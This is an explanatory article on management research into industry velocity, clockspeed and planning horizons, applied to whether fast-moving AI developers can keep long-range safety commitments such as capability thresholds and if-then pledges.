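# How the speed of industry change affects a company's capacity to plan for safety

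## What is a fast-changing industry, and how fast is AI by that standard?

Some industries change faster than others. An aircraft maker sells the same basic design for decades, while a film studio may know by the end of a weekend how a new release will do. Since the 1980s, management researchers have studied how this difference in speed, which they call industry velocity, affects the way companies decide and plan. AI developers, meaning the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have published promises about how they will test their models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find any. Some of those promises concern models that nobody has built yet. The research on industry velocity bears on whether a company that replaces its product every few months can keep a safety promise that reaches years ahead.

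Every safety measure has a lead time, the time between deciding on it and having it working. Suppose a developer needs a year to build a new kind of security for its models and releases a stronger model every four months. By the time the security works, the model that prompted it is three generations old. This replacement of models by more capable ones, called capability turnover, can make both safeguards and tests obsolete. How serious the problem is depends on how fast and how steadily the industry changes, which researchers have tried to measure in several ways.

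### A definition from the microcomputer business

The standard definition comes from *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments* (Bourgeois and Eisenhardt, 1988), a study of how top managers at four microcomputer firms made major decisions. It describes the industry as a high-velocity environment, one with "rapid and discontinuous change in demand, competitors, technology and/or regulation", so that the information managers hold is often wrong, missing or out of date. This unreliable information matters most for planning, because a plan is based on what the company knows when it draws the plan up, and in such an industry that knowledge quickly becomes outdated.

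*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989), a follow-up study of eight firms, describes what the managers faced in 1984 and 1985. The industry was adopting the UNIX operating system, 64K memory chips and a new kind of processor architecture. IBM had entered the market, Texas Instruments was in decline, and demand was growing at double-digit rates. Gavilan Computer, which had raised $31 million from venture capitalists, lost its technical lead through delays and indecision and filed for bankruptcy protection in October 1984.

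The definition gives no rate above which change counts as rapid, and many later researchers simply declared an industry high-velocity and repeated the 1988 wording. McCarthy, Lawrence and colleagues reviewed this literature in *A Multidimensional Conceptualization of Environmental Velocity* (2010) and found some odd classifications. One study classed biotechnology as high-velocity although its products took ten to twenty years to develop. One paper classed health care as high-velocity, while another classed it as moderate.

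### Clockspeed and other measures

Charles Fine, a management scholar at MIT, argued in *Industry Clockspeed and Competency Chain Design* (1996) that each industry has a clockspeed, a rate of change that an observer could measure. Process clockspeed is the rate at which production equipment becomes obsolete. Product clockspeed is the rate at which companies introduce new products, or the interval between product generations. Organisational clockspeed is the rate at which companies change their own structures, though Fine had no ready way to measure it.

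Fine's examples show how widely industries differ in speed. Intel at that time put about a billion dollars into a chip factory and expected it to be essentially obsolete in four years. Ford could put the same sum into an engine or assembly plant and expect it to bring in significant cash twenty years later. Both expectations were reasonable for their industries. New products also came at different rates, with Boeing launching slightly fewer than two major airliners a decade and Disney aiming for one big animated film a year.

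McCarthy and colleagues later reported a wider range. In their figures, film, toy and athletic-footwear companies launch new products every three to six months, while aircraft, petrochemical and paper companies do so every ten to twenty years. The aircraft figure conflicts with Fine's list of five Boeing airliners over three decades, which is one every six years from a single firm. The two sources presumably define a new product differently, and any figure for product clockspeed depends on that definition.

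Fine also observed that an industry's pace can be steady or uneven. Microprocessors improved steadily, as Moore's law predicted, whereas circuit boards hardly changed until surface-mount technology led to rapid improvement. The pace may also slow as an industry matures, or speed up after an innovation or the arrival of a new competitor. For planning, steadiness may matter as much as speed. Intel could budget for a plant with a four-year life because it knew in advance roughly how long the plant would be useful.

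Mendelson and Pillai (1999) built a single clockspeed index for the electronics industry from demand-side and supply-side factors. After allowing for product complexity, they found that companies in the faster segments developed products in less time, stabilised production sooner and reorganised more often. The finding covers only electronics, and the association alone does not show that a fast industry makes its companies faster, since fast companies also make their industry faster.

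The other approach is to count firms' competitive actions, such as product launches, price changes and acquisitions. *The Clock Is Ticking! Executive Temporal Depth, Industry Velocity, and Competitive Aggressiveness*, by Nadkarni, Chen and Chen, used news headlines to identify 20,418 such actions by 258 large American firms between 1996 and 2000, or about 17 per firm per year. It defines an industry's velocity as the average number of actions a year by its dominant firms, those that together hold more than 80 percent of the market. By this measure, computers, semiconductors, telecommunications and film were fast, while office furniture, tyres, food packaging, and metal and plastics were slow. The method allows many industries to be compared on the same measure, but it gives a minor price cut the same weight as a new product line, and it records only how often firms act, so it can't show whether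 the industry has changed course.

### Several speeds at once

McCarthy and colleagues set out to correct that omission and one other. Velocity in physics has a direction as well as a rate, and they argue that an industry's velocity should too. By direction they mean how continuous the change is. Steady gains in computer speed are an example of continuous change, while the move from film to digital photography was discontinuous. Change is more discontinuous when its direction shifts more often, more sharply and less predictably.

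Their other complaint is that "an industry" does not have one speed. They separate five dimensions, each with its own rate and direction:

- technology, which one might measure by new patents in a given period
- products, by new launches
- demand, by the change in industry sales
- regulation, by new and amended laws
- competition, by the change in the number and size of firms

Fashion is their worked example. Zara launched about 11,000 products a year and took about five weeks to get a typical product from design to shop. Over roughly the same period, the main trade rules for clothing, the Multi Fibre Arrangement of 1974, went through only minor changes before they expired in 2005. A manager who relied on an average of those two speeds would misjudge how fast both the products and the rules change.

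McCarthy and colleagues use "homology" for how similar the dimensions are, and "coupling" for how much a change in one causes a change in another. Biotechnology has low homology because its technology changes quickly and discontinuously, while its products and regulation change slowly. Yet its dimensions are tightly coupled. For example, when the United States limited stem cell research to twenty-one cell lines in 2001, the restriction held back the technology until the government reversed it in 2009. McCarthy and colleagues say an industry is in a "conflicted regime" when its dimensions change at different speeds but strongly affect each other. They suspect that this is common, and consider it especially hard for managers to track.

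Each department in a company works best when it changes at the same pace as the part of the outside world it deals with. Marketing, for example, should keep pace with demand. If those parts change at different speeds, the departments will too, and they may no longer fit together or share information. McCarthy and colleagues illustrate this theory with examples, but they did not measure coupling in fashion or any other industry, and they admit that their classification is somewhat arbitrary until someone does. The classification is still a better guide to AI than the single label "fast", because the evidence on AI's pace covers some of its five dimensions much better than others.

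### How fast AI moves

Product clockspeed is the easiest of these to measure, although AI has its own version of the Boeing problem. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, about eleven and sixteen weeks apart. By that count, AI is in the same group as toys and running shoes. Counting only whole version numbers gives a slower clockspeed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 twenty-nine months later, in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, thirteen months after GPT-5, and in November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even by the stricter count, OpenAI's latest gap of thirteen months is close to the yearly pace of Disney's animated films.

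Rivals can move even faster. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 set a record of 1,483 points on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Google's Gemini 3 passed it with 1,501 within a day, according to *The November Revolution* (2026), and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six days after that. One week proves little about the average rate, but it illustrates how briefly a developer can hold a lead.

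The best-known evidence of how fast the technology itself is changing comes from tests. FrontierMath is a hard mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Experts designed its most difficult part, Tier 4, to be out of reach of AI models, and the best model scored about 5 percent when it appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer tell strong models apart. FrontierMath is not a safety test, but any fixed set of problems that a developer uses to find out what its models can do can become outdated in the same way.

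METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that this length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but that the doubling took about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in 2025 up to August. Doubling every 210 days means growing a little more than threefold in a year, while doubling every 135 days means growing about six and a half times. Greenblatt nevertheless read the figures as a moderate speed-up with no very large jumps, so at that point AI looked more like Fine's microprocessors than his circuit boards.

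The closest look at the pace inside a developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

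The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may have sped up less. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even the lowest of these figures is above one, so the uncertainty is about how much faster Anthropic now moves. A planner would want to know, because a two-year plan could survive a rate of 1.1 with little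 change but would fail at 2.9.

METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. In McCarthy's terms this is very tight coupling, because each product speeds up development of the technology behind the next one, which toys, for example, do not do. If the guess is right, today's interval between models is a poor guide to the interval two years from now, and a developer that plans its safety work around today's interval will probably allow too little time.

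Forecasters have struggled to predict how fast AI will progress. The AI Futures Project publishes regular estimates of when AI will take over AI research. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one member's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI developer would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. On August 16, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier, and that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Twelve weeks later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that no one deliberately slows development by much. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers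 alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, even the member with the earliest forecast had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

The revision is evidence of how hard AI's progress is to foresee, even for people who forecast it for a living and publish their models. A single report moved their expectations by a year or more within one season. Bourgeois and Eisenhardt had this condition in mind when they wrote of information that becomes obsolete. The revision is not a second measurement of AI's speed, since it relies heavily on METR's estimate.

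AI is a fast-changing industry by any of the published measures of products, technology and rivals' moves, and its technological change appears to be speeding up. These figures don't measure how quickly regulation changes or how quickly a company can build and test a safeguard.

### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Most of these promises appear in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will test for severe risks and what they will do about them. A framework usually sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are supposed to apply. An if-then commitment specifies what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. For instance, a developer might promise that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until certain protections against theft and misuse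 are in place. Such commitments are attractive in a fast-changing industry because the company does not need to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive, though it does need to notice when one has arrived and have the protections ready by then.

It can be hard for a company to notice how much it has sped up, as Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in a confidential version that it might already have passed that mark, and that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July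 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. That was 118 days after July 15, longer than either of the gaps between its Opus releases in 2025.

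## Do planning horizons shorten when an industry speeds up?

A company's planning horizon is how far into the future its plans reach. Companies in fast industries might be expected to have shorter horizons, because a five-year forecast is of little use when products last six months. People who reason this way often conflate the claim that these companies plan less far ahead than others with the claim that they do better when they plan less far ahead. Either could be true without the other, and the difference matters for safety. If short horizons are only a habit of fast industries, a developer could plan its safety work years ahead with little disadvantage. But if short horizons help companies win, a developer that plans far ahead will lose ground to rivals that don't.

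### The oil companies after the 1970s

The best-known before-and-after comparison comes from the oil industry. For decades the large oil companies had stable prices and wrote long, detailed plans. The price shocks of the 1970s and the price collapse of 1986 made many of the forecasts behind them worthless. In *Strategic Planning in a Turbulent Environment*, Robert Grant (2003) used case studies that drew on interviews with planning managers to examine how eight of the world's largest oil companies changed their planning after the 1970s. Their plans came to cover fewer years and contain less detail. Headquarters put less effort into forecasting and more into setting demanding performance targets and a broad direction, and the business units worked out their own strategies within those limits. Grant concluded that the new systems helped the companies adapt but produced little innovation.

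Grant's study of oil companies is good evidence that companies shorten their plans when they lose confidence in their forecasts, but weaker evidence that they do so when their industry speeds up. Oil companies did not start launching products faster, and a refinery built in 1985 was not obsolete by 1990. In McCarthy and colleagues' terms, the direction of change became harder to predict, but much of the industry stayed slow. Grant also had no comparison group of companies in calmer industries. Shareholders were demanding higher returns in the same years, and that pressure alone could have shortened the plans.

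Shell, one of the largest of these companies, also looked well beyond the period its ordinary plans covered. *Strategic Planning and Organizational Flexibility in Turbulent Environments*, a study of Shell and Nokia, describes energy scenarios to 2050 that Shell published in 2008. Shell also made commitments that took many years to pay off. In June 1994 the consortium it led signed an agreement with the Russian government to develop two oil and gas fields off the island of Sakhalin. The larger phase, with a planned cost of up to $10 billion, began in 2003, and the first gas left for Japan in 2009. The terms changed before then, when a December 2006 agreement gave the Russian company Gazprom just over half of the project and cut Shell's share from 55 percent to 27.5 percent. A company can therefore shorten the plans it writes each year and still hold a few very long commitments.

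### Do companies in faster industries look less far ahead?

Comparing industries requires a way to measure planning horizons, and researchers have measured two different things. In *Time Horizon of Investments in the Resource Allocation Process*, Reilly, Souder and Ranucci (2016) reviewed nearly 130 articles and separated temporal orientation, which is how managers think about time, from investment horizon, which is how long they expect an investment to keep producing returns. The two can differ within one company, for example when managers say they are pursuing long-term value but act for the short term.

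*A Behavioral Understanding of Investment Horizon and Firm Performance* (Souder, Reilly and colleagues, 2016) estimates companies' investment horizons from their accounts, by dividing the price a company paid for its plants and equipment by the depreciation it reported each year. A company that paid $1.2 billion for its equipment and writes off $100 million a year evidently expects the equipment to last about twelve years. Across some 2,300 American manufacturers between 1991 and 2011, the average was 12.8 years. Industries differed so much that a fifteen-year horizon would be long for a maker of precision instruments and short for an oil refiner.

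These differences are roughly consistent with faster technology shortening horizons, and they match Fine's contrast between Intel's four-year chip factory and Ford's twenty-year engine plant. But they are not a clean test, because a refinery may simply be sturdier than a machine for making instruments. The measure also leaves out research, training and anything else the accounts don't record as a physical asset.

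According to a passage from the National Academies Press, long development times in pharmaceuticals and aircraft force companies to invest for the distant future. But the passage adds that companies within a single industry have different planning horizons, and that some succeed more than others. Managers still have choices within the limits set by their industry.

Nadkarni and colleagues, whose count of competitive moves appeared earlier as a measure of velocity, used executives' statements about time to estimate their temporal depth, which is how far into the past and future they look when thinking about events. The future part approximates a planning horizon. The statements came from letters to shareholders, the management discussion in annual filings, and conference calls with analysts, all from 1995 to 1999. Two coders marked every statement that gave a past or future date or a span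 of years. In a 1998 letter, for instance, the drug company Merck described what its medicines might cover by 2002, a horizon of four years.

For each company and year, the researchers then averaged the shortest, median and longest future spans. A company that mentioned spans of one, three and eleven years would score five. The average score was 4.88 years, with a standard deviation of 3.01, so companies differed a great deal. One distant date can raise a score by several years, so a score of five does not mean that a company had a five-year plan.

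The study's correlation table directly tests whether executives in faster industries look less far ahead, although the researchers did not set out to test this. Across 1,186 firm-years (one company in one year), the correlation between an industry's velocity and future temporal depth, meaning how far ahead executives look, was −0.04. This is not statistically significant, since a correlation in a sample this size has to exceed 0.06 in either direction. Even taken at face value, it means velocity accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in horizons. Executives in faster industries also referred to a slightly more distant past, with a correlation of 0.09.

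Companies in fast industries seem to buy equipment that they expect to replace sooner, while their executives talk about a future just as distant as executives in slower industries do. These findings are compatible, because someone who runs a computer company can expect to replace a production line in three years and still discuss where computing will be in ten. But the null result comes from a narrow sample, which contains only American companies that were at least ten years old, had more than $1 billion in assets and earned most of their revenue from one business. Young companies may have shorter horizons, and those that planned badly may not have survived to the age of ten.

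### Other causes of short horizons

Factors that have little to do with an industry's speed can also explain changes in planning horizons. Souder and Bromiley (2012), in *Explaining temporal orientation*, followed changes within companies over time, using the durability of the equipment they bought as a measure. Companies bought longer-lasting equipment when they performed well relative to their own aspirations. Paying executives in shares and options was associated with shorter-lived equipment, although companies often use such pay to encourage long-term thinking.

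How companies value future money also has a large effect. A company compares investments by discounting later returns at a yearly rate, and surveys cited by Souder, Reilly and colleagues found that the average company uses a rate about twice as high as finance textbooks recommend. If the proper rate is 8 percent and the company uses 16, the present value of $100 due in two years falls from $86 to $74, while that of $100 due in ten years falls from $46 to $23. The company will therefore reject many good long-term projects but accept most of the short ones, whether its industry is slow or fast. In a survey cited by Reilly and colleagues, nearly three-quarters of chief financial officers said they had turned down profitable projects because the returns were too far away.

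Competition is harder to separate from speed. Reilly and colleagues report that intense competition can push companies to launch products earlier, and even to release a low-quality product just to keep pace. Such an industry would look fast if measured by product launches, but rivalry would be driving the launches, and slower technology alone might not lengthen planning horizons. The review also reports that large companies tend to have longer planning horizons, that heavy debt reduces long-term spending on research, and that good recent results increase long-term investment. Because so many factors affect planning horizons, a short horizon in a fast-moving company is not by itself evidence that speed shortened it.

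### Why a match might help

The claim that companies do better with planning horizons suited to their industry rests on a theory called entrainment. Entrainment occurs when the rhythm of one system adjusts to that of a more powerful one, the "time-giver", as human sleep adjusts to day and night. A company's time-giver is its environment, including the cycles of technology, customers and rivals. According to the theory, companies adapt best when their milestones and pace match those cycles.

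Nadkarni and colleagues applied the theory to executives' planning horizons. In a slow industry, changes build up gradually and few are visible within a year, so executives who look far ahead should notice more and prepare sooner. In a fast industry, executives who look only a few months ahead will miss what is coming. Those who look very far ahead will rely on poor forecasts, and may be reluctant to abandon a long-term vision when conditions change. The researchers therefore expected that lengthening the horizon would always help in slow industries, but only up to a point in fast ones.

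The near-zero correlation between velocity and horizon counts against the version of this theory in which executives adjust their horizons to the pace of their industries, because horizons should then have been shorter in the fast ones. Temporal depth may instead be a stable personal tendency, as the researchers describe it. In that case, an industry would not change how far ahead its executives look, and some companies would have leaders who suit the industry better than others.

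### The best horizon in a fast industry

The study's outcome is competitive aggressiveness, which combines how many competitive moves a company makes in a year with how soon it acts after its rivals do. The study relates this measure to the previous year's horizons, controlling for company size, past performance, industry growth and other factors. It then runs separate regressions for the slower and faster halves of the sample.

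In slow industries, longer horizons went with more aggressive competition, with a coefficient of 0.07. In fast industries there were two coefficients, 0.15 for the horizon and −0.11 for its square. If *x* is the horizon's distance from the average, the predicted change in aggressiveness is

0.15*x* − 0.11*x*²

When *x* is small, the first term dominates, so a longer horizon helps. As *x* grows, the squared term turns the curve down, giving an inverted U. The curve peaks where its slope, 0.15 − 0.22*x*, equals zero, which is at *x* = 0.15 / 0.22, or about 0.68.

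The position of the peak depends on whether 0.68 is in years or standard deviations. According to the paper, the researchers centred their variables on the mean, which would leave *x* in years and put the peak at about five and a half years. But in the regression for slow industries, velocity has a coefficient of 0.80. If velocity were in its original units, ten more moves a year by an industry's leading companies would raise aggressiveness by 8, almost fifteen times its standard deviation of 0.55. The researchers therefore almost certainly expressed these variables in standard deviations. If they also squared the horizon in that form, the peak is 0.68 standard deviations, or about two years, above the average horizon, at close to seven years.

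The curve then gives the following predictions for fast industries. The conversion to years uses the average and standard deviation of the whole sample.

| Future temporal depth | Distance from average, in standard deviations | Predicted change in aggressiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 years | −1 | −0.26 |
| 4.9 years | 0 | 0 |
| 6.9 years | +0.68 | +0.05 |
| 7.9 years | +1 | +0.04 |
| 9.0 years | +1.36 | 0 |
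| 10.9 years | +2 | −0.14 |

The best horizon in a fast industry was therefore longer than the average one. A company with the average horizon could have looked up to nine years ahead without doing worse than it already was. A company whose horizon was three years shorter than average did much worse than one whose horizon was three years longer. Nadkarni and colleagues recommend "moderate-term thinking about the future" in fast industries, which for most companies in the sample would have meant lengthening their horizons a little, though a reader could easily take it as advice to shorten them.

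The location of the peak is uncertain. The coefficient of 0.15 has a standard error of 0.07, and varying it across its 95 percent confidence interval moves the peak from about five years to nearly nine. The curve is also flat near the top. Aggressiveness differs by only 0.05 between the average horizon and the best one, at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so a company lost little by missing the best horizon unless its own was very short or very long.

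Looking far into the past was associated with more aggressive competition in slow industries (coefficient 0.06) and less aggressive competition in fast ones (−0.16). Fast industries seem to reduce the value of old experience more clearly than the value of looking ahead.

### Does the right horizon improve performance?

According to the paper's summary, matched horizons maximise both aggressiveness (how often a company acts compared with its rivals) and performance. The researchers related horizons to aggressiveness, and aggressiveness to a combined measure of return on sales and return on assets, but they did not include horizons in the performance regressions. The simple correlation between future temporal depth and performance was 0.05, too small to be statistically significant.

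The indirect effect is also tiny. In fast industries, the coefficient linking aggressiveness to performance was 0.11. Multiplying it by the 0.05 gain in aggressiveness from moving to the best horizon gives an improvement in performance of about a hundredth of a standard deviation or less. The study supports the idea that very short and very long horizons are a disadvantage in fast industries, at least in how vigorously companies compete, but it offers almost no evidence that a company's profits depend on its choice of horizon.

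Souder, Reilly and colleagues tested performance directly and also found an inverted U. They compared each company's investment horizon with its industry's median, so that a chip maker wasn't at a disadvantage for having shorter-lived equipment than a refinery. As the relative horizon lengthened, return on assets in the following year rose, levelled off and then fell. Horizons at both extremes waste money. For example, a firm that buys a computer that will last three months will have to replace it constantly, while one that pays extra for a computer that will last thirty years will find it obsolete long before it wears out.

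Souder, Bromiley and colleagues concluded in *Does Investing in the Long Term Pay Off for Firms?* that most American manufacturers could gain by investing for longer, while a small group with extremely long horizons would gain by investing for less time. Companies that had both long horizons and shareholders who traded the stock relatively rarely performed best. However, the researchers fitted a single curve relating horizons to results across all industries, so they could not show whether the best relative horizon was the same in fast and slow ones.

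These results contradict the simple claim that companies do better with short horizons. They do not prove that any particular company would profit from a longer one, because good performance may be what allows a company to invest for the long term. Souder and Bromiley found evidence of this effect.

### Several horizons in one company

A biotechnology company might not want a single planning horizon, because its technology changes quickly but its products take a long time to develop. Judge and Spitzfaden (1995) studied eight such companies in *The Management of Strategic Time Horizons Within Biotechnology Firms*. In four of them, executives managed their strategic investments as a portfolio with different horizons.

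The researchers measured both the average length of each company's planning horizons and how widely they varied. A company with three six-year projects has the same average as one with projects of one, five and twelve years, but only the second has a varied portfolio. Companies with more varied portfolios tended to perform better financially. Such portfolios also seemed to require executives who could think about the business in relatively complex ways and a chief executive who understood the technology well.

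This result comes from only eight companies, so it is closer to a hypothesis than a finding, and successful companies may have started more kinds of project because they had the money. It does fit the Shell case, in which yearly plans existed alongside scenarios and investments that reached decades ahead. This kind of mixture can be invisible in an average such as 4.88 years. For safety work, having some long projects may matter more than the average, because only a long project can deliver a safeguard with a long lead time.

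### From competition to safety

The age and sources of these findings matter when applying them to safety. Nadkarni and colleagues chose 1995 to 2000 because they considered the economy relatively calm then, although the period included the boom in internet shares. They warn that competition in those years may have been unusual.

The horizons come from public documents, which executives write partly to impress investors. In one example from the paper, Biomet, a maker of medical devices, wrote in a letter that it looked forward to its "next twenty years of growth". Under the coding rules this counts as a twenty-year horizon, but it may have been only a pleasant way to end the letter. To check their method, the researchers asked 176 middle managers on a business course to write up a case study and fill in an established questionnaire about time. The future horizons in the write-ups correlated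 well with the questionnaire answers (0.71 to 0.78). This is good evidence that writing can reveal how far ahead a person looks, but weaker evidence about letters that a company prepares for its shareholders.

The greatest difficulty is that none of these studies measured accidents, product defects or whether companies kept their promises. A company scores lower for competitive aggressiveness if it postpones a launch to repair a dangerous fault than if it releases the faulty product on time. The planning horizon that produces the most competitive moves could therefore be too short for safety work.

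## How do companies in fast industries plan instead?

Companies that distrust their forecasts still have to choose products, hire people and set release dates. Much of the research on how they do this in fast industries consists of case studies of computer firms from the 1980s and 1990s. Eisenhardt, a management scholar at Stanford, wrote or co-wrote the best known of them. The successful firms in these studies planned in short steps, relied on current information more than forecasts, and changed their products on fixed dates. Larger studies support some of these practices, but others suggest formal planning can also help.

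The earliest of the case studies, *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments*, covers four microcomputer firms in a market where one bad decision could put a company out of business. The successful firms combined practices that seem incompatible. Their executives made major decisions carefully but quickly. The chief executive was powerful, but so was the rest of the management team. The firms chose bold strategies but carried them out in small, safe steps. Bourgeois and Eisenhardt offered these combinations as hypotheses, since four firms are too few to test them. They did not explain how executives could be both careful and quick.

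### Fast and slow decisions at eight firms

Eisenhardt studied that question at eight microcomputer firms with 50 to 500 employees. At each firm, the researchers asked the chief executive about recent major decisions and picked one or two with high stakes. Two interviewers then questioned every member of the top management team about facts and dates, and the researchers combined the answers into a timeline. They measured how long each decision took, from the first deliberate step, such as calling a meeting or looking for information, to the point when the company committed itself to act.

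Four of the firms Eisenhardt studied took six weeks to four months to decide questions such as whether to develop a new product or find a partner. The other four took six to eighteen months over similar questions.

Eisenhardt found that teams that decided quickly used more information than slow teams, and that this information was about the present. Earlier researchers had assumed that quick deciders save time by looking at less information and fewer options. Zap's executives checked orders every day and engineering schedules every week, and the head of finance ran a computer model of the company weekly. Omicron's executives, by contrast, spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends. The fast teams averaged 2.5 regular operations meetings a week, compared with one for the slow teams. Current figures helped the fast teams notice problems early. Zap, for example, started looking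 for a partner because its model predicted that the company would run short of cash.

The fast teams also tended to compare more options at the same time. While Zap negotiated with several possible partners, it looked into bank loans, venture capital and a public share offering. When its first choice of partner withdrew, the chief executive quickly made a deal with the second. Presidential spent nine months on a single product option, and when that collapsed, it took another five months to find a new one. But Omicron was slow even though it compared its options side by side, and Triumph chose a new product quickly from only two candidates.

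### Advice and tactical plans at Triumph

The chief executives of the fast firms consulted the whole management team but relied mainly on one or two of its most experienced members, whom Eisenhardt calls counselors. These were often older people who had worked with the chief executive before and had no great ambitions left, so the chief executive could talk to them openly. Three of the slow firms had no such adviser, and Omicron's two were only 32 and 33 years old. If a fast team could not agree, the chief executive decided, often together with the head of the department most affected. Slow teams tended to wait for full agreement, for a deadline, or for a plan's opponents to leave the company.

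Triumph, for example, changed its strategy in six weeks. The firm was losing money when a new chief executive arrived, and nobody on the existing team had enough experience to act as a counselor, so he hired a 55-year-old consultant who had run two companies and whom he had known for about fifteen years. After about two weeks of conversations throughout the firm, the chief executive had the team consider four options: refining the current strategy, adopting a new one, selling the firm's technology or closing the firm. While the executives compared these, they also specified a new product, scheduled three product releases and drew up a new budget for the coming year. They kept the sale of the technology as a plan for the worst case.

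Omicron's executives, facing a similar choice, spent a year deciding whether to change strategy and another six months choosing a new one. When the research ended, they still had not changed their budgets or engineering priorities.

Eisenhardt argues that working out budgets and schedules at the same time as the strategy speeds up a decision, because executives can soon tell from the details whether an option is practical, and because concrete plans make them less anxious about a big decision. The fast firms kept their plans short. Promise, for example, summarised its strategic direction in three pages. Zap's executives also set milestones that would trigger a public share offering, a plan with the same form as an if-then commitment.

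### Did deciding quickly make these firms successful?

The fast firms generally did better the following year. Promise's sales rose by 500 percent and Triumph's by 50 percent, while Presidential's fell by 30 percent and Neutron went bankrupt. But Eisenhardt calls the evidence on performance "tenuous", and the firms' earlier results give good reason for caution. All four fast firms already had rising sales in 1984, and none of the slow ones did. Executives at a growing company have more money and more willing partners, so they may find it easier to decide quickly. They may also remember their decisions more favourably in interviews.

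Omicron is the best evidence that speed itself helped. Its sales were flat under a chief executive whom colleagues blamed for procrastinating, then rose by 50 percent in the first year under a more decisive successor. But the successor also made several other changes, so even this case does not isolate the effect of speed.

The sample also leaves out any company that decided quickly, chose badly and closed before the researchers could interview its executives. Eisenhardt acknowledges that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive might lead to fatal errors. Many companies may have failed this way in a market where one mistake can end a company, and including them could weaken the link between speed and success.

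In *Antecedents and Outcomes of Decision Speed in Different Environmental Contexts*, Judge and Miller (1991) tested the idea on 32 organisations in biotechnology, textiles and hospital care. Organisations that considered several alternatives at once decided faster in all three industries, which supports Eisenhardt's finding. Faster decisions were associated with better performance only in biotechnology, which Judge and Miller treated as the high-velocity industry. Biotechnology products take a long time to develop, so a quick decision doesn't necessarily mean a short project.

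### Fixed rules, cheap probes and regular dates

In *The Art of Continuous Change*, Brown and Eisenhardt (1997) looked at the whole range of products that a company develops rather than at single decisions. Between 1993 and 1995 they studied nine business units of computer companies and conducted 81 interviews. They set aside the three middling units to sharpen the contrast between the best and the worst. They judged success as the interviewees did, mainly by whether projects kept to schedule, reached the market in time and met customers' needs. At the three successful units, which they call Titan, Midas and Cruising, 20 of 21 current projects were on time for the market. At the three less successful units, NewWave, Saturn and Wanderer, only 2 of 19 were, although one of Wanderer's projects was too new to judge.

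The successful firms had a few strict rules. Everyone knew who was responsible for a product's definition, schedule and profits, and how each project ranked. Cruising's managers listed all their projects in order of priority and drew a line across the list, and anyone who wanted to move a project above the line had to remove another. The firm put few rules on the design work, and its engineers could change a product until the last moment.

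Saturn and Wanderer instead prescribed the development process in detail. Each developer completed a step to specification and passed the work on, but nobody was responsible for the product as a whole. One of Saturn's products sold a tenth of what the firm had expected, because no one had adjusted it as the market changed. NewWave had too few rules, and all six of its projects were late. Its meetings had no agendas, and a vice president would walk down the hall and tell developers to add a feature.

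The successful firms prepared for the future with cheap probes, small experiments and inquiries that reveal something about where the market may go. They built experimental products, formed alliances with demanding customers and suppliers, assigned certain people to think about the future, and met regularly to discuss it. Midas assigned five to ten developers to an experimental product, compared with about forty to a main one. A probe could also help a firm anticipate regulation. Titan's software depended on European tax rules, and its partner, an accounting firm, explained what the coming changes would mean before the law passed.

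Saturn and NewWave each spent several months writing a comprehensive strategy and then staked their products on that single view of the future. Customers adopted a new technology later than Saturn's managers expected, and the firm lost touch with its customers for a year. NewWave based its strategy on a mistaken assumption about technology, which its managers were too busy with current projects to check.

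Brown and Eisenhardt were most surprised by how the successful firms moved from one product to the next. Titan did so every 18 months and Midas every 24, while Cruising replaced each product after a year and the underlying platform after two. This is time pacing, which means making changes on a schedule instead of waiting for events to force them.

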